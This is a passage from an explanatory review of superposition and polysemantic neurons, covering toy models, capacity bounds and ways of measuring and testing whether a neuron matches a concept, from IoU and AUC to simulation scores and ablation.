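When one concept is present, the readouts after ReLU are perfect. When two are present, the readouts show the right concepts at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when none is present.

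Neither neuron stands for one concept. Neuron 2 rises for B and falls for C. Only A raises neuron 1, but B and C both lower it. Its activation is 1 for A alone, 0.5 for A with B, and 0 for all three, so it doesn't measure how strongly A is present. Its apparent match with A also depends on the triangle's arbitrary orientation. Turning the triangle counterclockwise by 30 degrees puts A at (0.87, 0.5), B at (−0.87, 0.5) and C at (0, −1). Neuron 2 now rises for both A and B, but every readout in the table stays the same because the readouts depend only on the angles between the directions.

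The scheme works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each appears independently in half of the inputs, all three occur together in one input out of eight. At 5%, all three occur together in one input out of 8,000, and about 95% of the inputs that contain any of the concepts contain just one.

Concepts are harder to read out when their strengths vary. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.4, their readouts are 0.8 and −0.1, so ReLU removes B altogether. The activation vector still contains the information, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues show by letting the directions stand for red, green and blue. If a colour mixes at most two of these, its point in the plane determines it uniquely, so a better readout could recover B. If a colour can mix all three, no readout can always recover the strengths, because different colours can share a point. For example,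 a dark red with a third of full red and no green or blue falls on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds of full green and blue.

### The toy model and the effect of sparsity

Nobody trained the triangle. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would produce arrangements like it, so they built a very small network and gave it artificial data in which they knew all the concepts. Each input is a list of $n$ strengths. Each strength $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to reproduce it:

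$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The loss $L$ is the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for how much each concept matters.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues had a small network represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four concepts as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

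A calculation with two equally important concepts and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Let each concept be present with probability $p = 1 - S$. If the network gives the dimension to one concept and always guesses the average for the other, its expected loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it stores the two in opposite directions, it makes an error only when both are present, missing the weaker one and underestimating the stronger one by the same amount. The expected loss is then $p^2/3$, which is lower whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it. Sparsity favors sharing because rare concepts seldom occur together, while ignoring a concept causes error whenever it occurs.

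The calculation depends on ReLU, because without it one concept would produce a negative reading for the other. Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear version of the network never uses superposition. The pentagon also needs the bias $b$. Its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if they have length 1, each concept raises its neighbours' readouts by about 0.31. A negative bias can cancel this false signal.

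As the researchers varied sparsity and importance, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring a concept, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. They measured the share of a dimension that each concept receives as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the concept's direction and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For the triangle this is $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, so three concepts use up two dimensions. In networks with 400 concepts and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers suspected that such neat shapes were partly a quirk of their model.

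When concepts often occurred together, the network tended to store them at right angles, and it overlapped concepts that rarely occurred together instead. If large networks do the same, we should expect a polysemantic neuron's concepts to look unrelated, since concepts that never appear together interfere least when they share a neuron.

Elhage and colleagues don't claim to have invented the idea. They say it is very unclear which of their toy model's findings carry over to real networks. The toy model is trained to reproduce every concept on a list its designers wrote, whereas a language model is trained to predict text and can discard any information that doesn't help.

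In real networks, the representations of separate concepts do seem to add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result, and across ten further examples the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. Additivity is what Paul Smolensky meant by superposition in 1990. It doesn't require more concepts than dimensions, so these results support the linear part of the theory but don't test whether networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

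### How many concepts can be present at once

A plane has unusually little room for storing concepts. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. The more dimensions a layer has, the less its concepts need to overlap. Small overlaps can still add up, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues work out how many concepts can be present before the overlaps cause mistakes. They draw on compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, and on frame theory, which studies sets of vectors with more members than the space has dimensions.

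Their model uses the same formula as the toy model, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$, but each concept is either present or absent. The readout succeeds if it is positive for exactly the concepts that are present.

One of their examples has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair has an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. If three concepts are present, the readout for an absent concept can reach at most 3/7, and the readout for a present one can fall no lower than 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between those values always separates them. With four present, both readouts can equal 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination. The method is therefore guaranteed to work only for up to three concepts, although the researchers also show a case with six present in which the readout makes no mistakes.

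They prove a general version of this for directions of length 1 that all overlap by the same amount, apart from sign, and that also form what mathematicians call a tight frame, which means roughly that they cover the space evenly. For $n$ such directions in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d + 1$, the readout works for every combination of up to

$$k = \left\lfloor \tfrac12 \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{d(n-1)}{n-d}}\, \right\rceil \right\rfloor$$

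concepts. This limit grows roughly with $\sqrt d$. The triangle has $n = d + 1$ and does slightly better than the formula would suggest, with a limit of two, because all its overlaps are negative.

The readout can handle more concepts at once in typical combinations than in the worst ones. If each concept is present independently with the same small probability, the readout works with high probability for up to the order of $d/\log n$ concepts at once, provided that the directions are spread evenly and overlap little. For 100,000 concepts in 10,000 dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is 100 and $d/\log n$ is about 870, ignoring constant factors. Constant factors matter in small layers. For 50 concepts in 25 dimensions, the theorem about typical combinations can't guarantee success with even 50% confidence.

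The theorems show that a layer could store many sparse concepts and recover them with a very simple readout. They assume good directions and don't show that training finds them. They also assume that concepts occur independently, but a report of a football match brings in teams, scores, injuries and stadiums together. Real inputs may therefore contain bad combinations more often than they would if concepts were independent. But training might separate such concepts, as it did in the toy model.

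### Why the axes matter in some layers

This geometry concerns the angles between concepts, which do not determine how the concepts line up with neurons. No axis in the toy model's compressed layer is special. For any rotation $O$, the model behaves exactly the same with weights $OW$ as with $W$, because $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$.

A transformer's architecture gives no reason to expect a concept to lie along a coordinate of the residual stream. One could rotate the stream and everything that attention and the MLPs write into it, then undo the rotation wherever they read from it. Leaving aside complications from normalisation, the model's output would stay the same.

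An MLP's hidden layer does have a privileged basis. Rotating the triangle of concepts in superposition made no difference before, but here it can change which concepts survive the ReLU. In the triangle's original position, ReLU on the two neurons leaves A at (1, 0), moves B to (0, 0.87) and sends C to (0, 0), so C disappears. If the triangle is first rotated by 45 degrees, ReLU puts A at (0.71, 0.71), B at (0, 0.26) and C at (0.26, 0). All three are now nonzero, and each neuron responds to two of them.

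A privileged basis makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons, but other pressures can outweigh this effect. Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the compressed layer of their toy model, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. They used ten concepts and five neurons, trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. When concepts were dense, each neuron tended to serve one concept. As sparsity rose, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both single-concept and polysemantic neurons.

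The researchers point out a flaw in this experiment. A network that only copies its input doesn't need the extra ReLU, and training tends to bypass it, for example by making the biases positive so that the neurons behave linearly. They therefore trained another network to output the absolute value of each input, which does need a nonlinearity, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They report that networks can compute this in superposition too, so networks can compute with overlapping concepts as well as store them.

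### Two networks with the same concepts

Comparing networks neuron by neuron can make them look less alike than they are if they mix concepts in different ways. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives an example in which each neuron in one network responds to a single concept, and each neuron in the other mixes three concepts equally. If the concepts are uncorrelated, a single-concept neuron correlates at only $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58, with a mixed neuron that includes its concept. Two networks can also look different when their neurons mix the same number of concepts. If one pairs concepts as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best-matched neurons share one concept out of two and correlate at 0.5.

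Longon and colleagues checked that training produces such differences. They trained pairs of toy networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons on 64 concepts, changing only the random starting weights. Across the concepts that both networks in a pair represented, almost every neuron's weights had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network. Comparing the units of sparse autoencoders trained on each network, instead of the neurons, raised the similarity score sharply for 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for 8, possibly because those two networks had few concepts in common.

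Many researchers avoid matching neurons and use measures that ignore rotation. Representational similarity analysis, for example, measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, prove that superposition can lower these scores too. If the concepts are uncorrelated and equally variable, the score depends only on how similar the two networks' $W^\top W$ matrices are. For independent random mixtures of $n$ concepts into $m$ neurons, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, the score is about $m/n$. Two networks that each compress the same 1,000 concepts into 50 neurons would score about 0.05. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their concepts scored higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them.

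In theory, the different measures help separate the causes of polysemanticity. A pure rotation changes which concepts each neuron responds to but not $W^\top W$, so it lowers neuron-by-neuron scores without affecting representational similarity. Concepts whose directions aren't perpendicular, as in the example with $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$, can lower both. But if each layer has enough dimensions for all its concepts, linear regression can still predict one network's activations exactly from the other's. If regression fails even though both networks represent the same concepts, crowding is a good explanation. With real networks, however, nobody knows beforehand that the concepts are the same.

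The evidence from real networks is less clear. Longon and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different starting weights. Using sparse autoencoder units raised the matching score in both layers they tested of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the middle layer's simpler concepts were already fairly separate, so the autoencoder's errors outweighed its benefits. They also concede that the autoencoders may construct new representations rather than undo superposition.

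Liu and colleagues found that, for most of the pairs and layers they tested in the image models DINO and CLIP, one model's autoencoder units predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's, so some of this advantage may come from the training objective.

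Both studies depend on different networks mixing concepts in different ways, which may not hold for every concept. Liu and colleagues note that some cells in the visual cortex, including face-selective cells, have very similar preferences across individuals and even species. This suggests that some prominent concepts reliably have dedicated neurons.

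## Measuring whether a neuron matches a concept

To measure a match, a researcher needs two lists made from the same inputs: the neuron's activation on each input, and a label for whether the concept is present. The simplest measures also need a threshold, above which the neuron counts as firing. Let $N$ be the set of inputs on which the neuron fires, $C$ the set of inputs that contain the concept, and $|N|$ the number of inputs in $N$. Then

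$$\text{precision} = \frac{|N\cap C|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N\cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|N\cap C|}{|N\cup C|}$$

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on instances of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the neuron fires. Intersection over union (IoU) falls when the neuron fires on other inputs or misses instances of the concept, and it equals 1 only if $N$ and $C$ are identical. Many papers report the F1 score instead, $2|N\cap C|/(|N|+|C|)$, which gives larger numbers but ranks candidate matches in the same order.

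Precision and recall swap if one uses the concept to predict when the neuron will fire, instead of treating the neuron as a detector of the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, predict the neuron from the concept, so their recall is precision as defined above, and vice versa. In all the figures below, the neuron is the detector.

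### One neuron at two thresholds

Suppose a text has a million tokens, and 1,000 of them belong to river names. At a low threshold, a neuron fires on 5,000 tokens, and 900 of them belong to river names. At a high threshold, it fires on only 300 tokens, and 285 of them belong to river names.

| Measure | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.285 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.95 |
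| IoU | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy (share of all tokens classified correctly) | 99.58% | 99.93% |
| Share of the uncertainty about rivers removed (mutual information) | 57% | 25% |

At the low threshold, the neuron fires on nearly every river token, but 82% of its firings are on other tokens. At the high threshold, its firing is a fairly reliable sign of a river token, but it misses more than 70% of them. IoU and F1 are higher at the high threshold, while mutual information is higher at the low one. Accuracy is useless here because a neuron that never fires would score 99.90%, more than this neuron scores at the low threshold.

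The neuron's weaker activations are also much less specific to river names than its strong ones. Of the 4,700 tokens between the two thresholds, only 615 (13%) belong to river names. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would conclude that the neuron responds almost exclusively to river names.

### Overlap in images

Researchers first used IoU to label neurons in image networks. A convolutional network applies each unit at every position in a picture, so the unit produces a coarse map of activations rather than one number. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these maps with Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they chose the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed and enlarged its maps to the size of the pictures. They then computed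 the IoU, over the whole collection, between the regions where the unit exceeded its threshold and the regions labelled with each of 1,197 concepts. They called the unit a detector of a concept if this IoU was above 0.04.

This cut-off is low. If a unit's firing region and the concept's region are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that less than 8% of each region overlaps the other. But the method also limits how high many scores can be. If a unit fires on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 20% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if the unit fires only on pixels that belong to the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for showing that a particular unit represents a concept such as lamps.

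They also asked people whether the chosen labels described the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people found interpretable, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had few words for the simple patterns those units respond to. Raters saw only strong activations, so this check measures precision at a high threshold.

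### Why a high ROC score can be weak evidence

A researcher can avoid choosing a threshold by trying all of them. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is how often the neuron fires on inputs without the concept. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen input without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

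If we join the known points with straight lines, the river neuron has an AUC of about 0.95. This looks excellent, but the low threshold produces 4,100 false alarms against 900 correct firings. The ROC curve hides them because they are only 0.4% of the 999,000 tokens that have nothing to do with rivers. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs with the concept, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

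$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.0041$, precision would be 99.5% if half of all tokens belonged to river names. When one in a thousand does, precision is 18%. The AUC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on $\pi$.

Suppose a more extreme neuron activates most strongly on 9,990 tokens unrelated to rivers, next most strongly on all 1,000 river tokens, and less on everything else. Its AUC is 0.99, but its precision is at most 9.1% at any threshold.

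The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, or average precision) is more informative for rare concepts. Its chance level is $\pi$, here 0.001, instead of 0.5. The neuron with an AUC of 0.99 has an AUPRC of about 0.05. The original river neuron has an AUPRC of about 0.44 if the correct firings are spread evenly between the thresholds.

Precision depends on how common the concept is in the test data. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) scored every neuron in several language models by average precision and called a neuron an "expert" in a concept if its score exceeded a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9. The test data had 400 sentences about the concept and 1,000 about other things. On this set, a neuron that fires on 90% of the concept's sentences and 10% of the others has a precision of 78%. If only one sentence in a thousand were about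 the concept, as may well be true of ordinary text, the same neuron's precision would be under 1%.

An expert in this sense can respond to more than one concept. A neuron that passes a cut-off of 0.5 for "dog", for example, may also pass it for "cat". The method seems well suited to comparing concepts, which was Fedzechkina and colleagues' purpose. The overlap between two concepts' sets of experts correlated at up to 0.79 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are, and the correlation was highest at the loosest cut-off.

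### Telling the right concept from a similar one

A good measure should give a slightly wrong concept a lower score than the right one. Suppose a neuron fires on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet". "Dog" has perfect recall, since the neuron fires on every dog, and "animal" has perfect precision, since everything it fires on is an animal. Only IoU and F1 score "pet" higher than both "dog" and "animal".

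Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. In one, they randomly deleted half the labels of a neuron's correct concept, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other, they added as many random false labels as there were true ones, which makes it too broad. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. IoU, F1, AUPRC, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity passed. Precision alone, recall alone, accuracy and AUC failed.

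Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. If a neuron is active on exactly the 1,000 tokens out of a million that are labeled with a concept, and half of those labels are deleted, precision falls from 1 to 0.5. AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975, because the 500 tokens that lost their labels are a tiny share of the 999,500 now counted as lacking the concept. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, AUC could still detect superfluous labels. The problem with rare concepts matters most for dictionary features, which are trained to be active rarely.

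Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. As a further check, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how reliably each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, using neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neuron for a class in an image classifier. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, ahead of IoU and F1 at 0.81 and precision at 0.67. They think correlation works better because it uses the whole range of activations, whereas no single threshold suits every neuron. However, training assigns one class to each output neuron, so this ranking of the measures may be less reliable for polysemantic neurons in hidden layers.

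### Mutual information, saliency and selectivity

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(N;C) = \sum_{n,c} p(n,c)\,\log\frac{p(n,c)}{p(n)\,p(c)}$$

Here $n$ is whether the neuron fires and $c$ is whether the concept is present. If $n$ instead records the neuron's activation in finer categories, no threshold is needed. Mutual information is higher at the river neuron's low threshold because silence is then very informative, with only about one silent token in 10,000 belonging to a river name. The measure also doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship, so a neuron that fired on everything except rivers would get a perfect score.

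*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used mutual information to look for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The data came from visits to a hospital's emergency department, with 64 features for each patient, such as heart rate and previous admissions. The concepts were diagnostic codes, ranging from 24 broad categories to several thousand specific conditions. The "neurons" were the 2,304 coordinates of the layer outputs (192 for each of 12 layers), rather than hidden units of an MLP.

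For neuron $i$ and concept $j$, they measured saliency by what they call surprisal:

$$s_{ij} = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of neurons } n \text{ with } I_{nj}\ge I_{ij}}{\text{number of neurons}}\right)$$

Selectivity is the neuron's surprisal for the concept divided by its total surprisal across all the concepts in the list, $s_{ij}/\sum_c s_{ic}$. A neuron is salient for a concept if few other neurons carry as much information about that concept, and selective if it ranks much higher for that concept than for the others in the list.

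They ran the search for four prediction tasks, and for each task they reported the neuron and concept with the best balance of both scores. The table gives surprisal as the neuron's rank among the 2,304 neurons for that concept.

| Prediction task | Concept | Neuron's rank | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
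| Hospitalization | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Knauer and Rodner conclude that some neurons are moderately salient and selective, but that none is a grandmother cell. Even "moderately" may overstate the match, because surprisal depends only on rank. The best neuron for a concept gets the maximum of 7.74 even if no neuron carries much information about that concept. A selectivity of 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of the neuron's strong activations involve congenital malformations. The study doesn't report precision or recall for these neurons, so we don't know how good they would be as detectors.

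### Matches that arise by chance

Anyone who searches enough neurons will find some that match a concept by luck. Suppose three of 20 texts are about rivers, and each of 2,304 neurons fires on three texts chosen at random. There are 1,140 ways to choose three texts from 20, so we should expect about two neurons to match the concept perfectly. With thousands of texts, a perfect accidental match is practically impossible, but weaker ones still occur. Testing 2,304 neurons against 24 concepts gives 55,296 pairs, of which about 2,800 would pass a 5% significance test even if there were no real associations.

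Knauer and Rodner corrected for this by multiplying the smaller of two p-values, one for surprisal and one for selectivity, by twice the number of pairs. With $C$ concepts and $N$ neurons, the smallest possible p-value for surprisal is $1/N$. Multiplying it by $2NC$ gives $2C$, so surprisal can never produce a significant result, and the two significant results depend entirely on selectivity. The p-value for selectivity assumes that a neuron's scores for different concepts are independent, but diagnoses often occur together and specific codes fall under general ones. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge this weakness.

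*ConceptTracer*, a later paper from the same group, replaces both parts of the method. It defines saliency as normalised mutual information, so the score reflects the strength of the association rather than the neuron's rank. To test significance, the program shuffles the patients' labels many times and records the highest score anywhere in the network after each shuffle. A real score is significant only if shuffling rarely produces one as high. Each patient's set of codes stays together during shuffling, which preserves the relationships among codes, and using the highest score from each shuffle corrects for the size of the search.

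In a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of neurons passed the tests for both saliency and selectivity. The best matches included depressive episodes, obesity and circulatory disease, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. The change might be due to the new model, a different sample of patients or the new measure. Whatever the cause, the two earlier matches don't look robust.

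A significance test only rules out chance. With a million tokens, even a very weak association can be significant, so a researcher also has to report its strength. It helps to choose the neuron on one part of the data and measure precision and recall on another, because a neuron that scored well by luck on the first part usually won't score as well on the second.

### The choice of concepts

Every score also depends on which concepts one tests. In *ConceptTracer*, a neuron equally associated with every concept on a list has a selectivity of 1/24 if the list has 24 codes and 1/354 if it has 354. As a result, the study's significant matches fell into two clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad categories than for the specific diagnoses. One can't compare selectivity between studies that use different lists.

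A fixed list may also lack the right concept. Bau and colleagues note that a unit scores badly if Broden has no label for what it detects. In one case, their method labeled a unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as responding to horizontal lines. They also kept only the best label for each unit, so a unit that detected two unrelated things would appear to detect only one.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. The set of inputs that activate a neuron is then also a concept, whether or not people have a name for it, and whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. As with the "Jedi" cell, some concept will always fit, so it is more useful to measure how close the neuron's set comes to a set that people chose for other reasons.

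They distinguish three strengths of match. For a single neuron, with $C \setminus N$ for the part of $C$ outside $N$ and $C \mathbin{\triangle} N$ for the inputs in exactly one of the two sets, these are:

- **Detection:** $\mu(C \setminus N) = 0$. The neuron fires on every instance of the concept, except perhaps a set with probability zero. This is perfect recall and says nothing about precision.
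- **Separation:** $N = C$ on the data. The neuron fires on all of the instances and nothing else, and $\mu(C \mathbin{\triangle} N)$ measures how far it falls short.
- **Approximation:** $\nu(C \mathbin{\triangle} \tilde N) \le \varepsilon$, where $\tilde N$ includes every point in the space of possible activation vectors at which the neuron would fire, whether or not any data lie there.

The measure $\mu$ weights inputs in the data, and $\nu$ weights points in the whole space. A neuron could perfectly separate rivers from everything else in a collection of news articles and still fire on many kinds of things that never appear in them. If so, it might approximate the concept of a river badly.

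The separation error has the same drawback as accuracy when concepts are rare. A neuron that never fired would have an error of 0.001, which is lower than the river neuron's error at the low threshold (0.0042) and not much higher than its error at the high one (0.00073). In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues mostly report F1, which avoids this problem.

Their main theoretical result concerns which concepts a single ReLU neuron could separate at all. Such a neuron fires when $w\cdot x + b > 0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. If $X$ is the set of all inputs and $\mathrm{Conv}$ fills in the space between the points of a set, one neuron can separate $C$ if and only if

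$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(X\setminus C)}=\varnothing$$

Suppose a layer represents temperature as a position on a line. One neuron can separate "hot" from other temperatures by firing above some point. No single neuron can separate "lukewarm", because there are other temperatures on both sides of it, but two neurons can if one fires above 30 degrees, the other fires below 40, and we require both to fire. Even a large group of neurons can't separate "very hot or very cold" in this way, because if they all fire at both extremes, they also all fire at every temperature in between.

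A low score for the best single neuron may therefore be due to the concept's shape. Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two-dimensional test data in which one concept was surrounded by others. The best single unit had an F1 of 0.41 for that concept, while seven units firing together reached 0.89. Training can also cause a low score. One unit could in principle have matched another concept perfectly, but in one trained autoencoder the best unit scored 0.48 and three together scored nearly 1.

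### Descriptions from the strongest activations

Researchers who don't want to be limited to a fixed list of concepts usually start from a neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest, and describe what they have in common. In 2023, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI automated this for GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read the excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description. A language model then used the description alone to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations.

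Top-activating examples can mislead because they may suggest one clear meaning for a neuron in one dataset and a different one in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated the neuron most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

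To test how common this was, two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 randomly chosen neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

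Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the top-ranked sentences in each come from different clusters. Some words do become steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction, but most of these trends were specific to one dataset. In novels, 27% of the tested pairs of words and neurons showed a steady trend, but only about 7% of pairs showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

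Random directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of cases. This suggests that there was nothing special about BERT's neurons, but the neurons tested were coordinates of the layer's output vector, which has no privileged basis. Bau and colleagues got the opposite result in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which does have a privileged basis. When they randomly rotated the layer's 256 units, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held exactly the same information. The AlexNet test was also stricter. It used IoU to check whether a unit matched a concept fixed in advance across a whole collection of pictures, whereas people in the BERT test could find any pattern in ten sentences.

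### What a simulation score leaves out

Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions on new sentences. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 best-described neurons, those with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description, then checked whether the neuron fired on them in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for whatever made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description.

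The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their descriptions, but only 50% of the inputs they fired on fit. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when descriptions were assigned to neurons at random. The descriptions were informative but often wrong in specific ways. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Simulation scores had almost no correlation with F1 in this group (−0.1), though the group included only scores of 0.8 or higher.

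The high simulation scores came from the choice of test excerpts. Each neuron was scored on ten excerpts, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001" but fires only on 2000. If 0.1% of excerpts mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is $1-(1-0.001)^5$, or about 0.5%. The simulation score would almost always be perfect, even though half the description is false. Oikarinen and colleagues later found the same weakness more generally. Correlation passes both their tests on randomly sampled inputs, but it does not penalise overly broad concepts when half the inputs are top-activating.

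However, Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a very low threshold. A neuron like the one for rivers would do badly on their test even if its strong activations were almost entirely about rivers. Their results show that the descriptions don't cover everything the neurons respond to, but some could still describe the strong activations accurately.

Evaluation has since become more demanding. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey newer methods that test a description on inputs that don't fit it, called distractors, as well as on inputs that do. Other methods ask a language model to predict whether a neuron will fire on a text, which is simpler than predicting exact activations. Some write several descriptions for one neuron, since a single phrase may not cover a polysemantic neuron. Simulation scores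 are still the most common automated check. Another drawback of these scores is that a high one may partly reflect the simulating model's own ability to guess patterns. Several evaluations from 2025 also still use AUC, although it works poorly for rare concepts.

The choice of test data can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues searched Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, for dictionary features that match the first letter of a token. A rule describing the feature for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The feature was also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to a "b" near the start of a token rather than to "b" as the first letter.

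The methods that Feldhus and Kopf consider most rigorous change a neuron's activation and check whether the model's output shifts as the description predicts.

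## Testing whether a network uses the match

A neuron's activity can match a concept perfectly even if the rest of the network doesn't use it, as with the invented neuron for computer code. Correlational measures can't detect this, so researchers change the neuron's activation and observe the effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes between the information present in a part of a network, the information the network uses, and the role the part plays in using it. For example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many areas of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object.

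Suppose a language model has a neuron that is active only on French text. If turning the neuron off makes the model worse at predicting French, the model uses it. The neuron could raise the probability of French words, lower the probability of English words, or help only with accents. To find out which, researchers have to look at the mistakes the model makes without the neuron. It might switch to English in the second case and write "ecole" for "école" in the third.

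### Removing a part and swapping a part

To ablate a neuron, a researcher runs the network on an input and records some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. She then runs it again on the same input, holding the neuron at a fixed value and letting every later layer recompute. Mueller and colleagues write the difference as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

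Here $m$ is the measure, $x$ is the input, $z$ is the part, $z_1$ is its natural value and $z_2$ is the replacement. "Do" marks a value the researcher imposes. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is 0.3.

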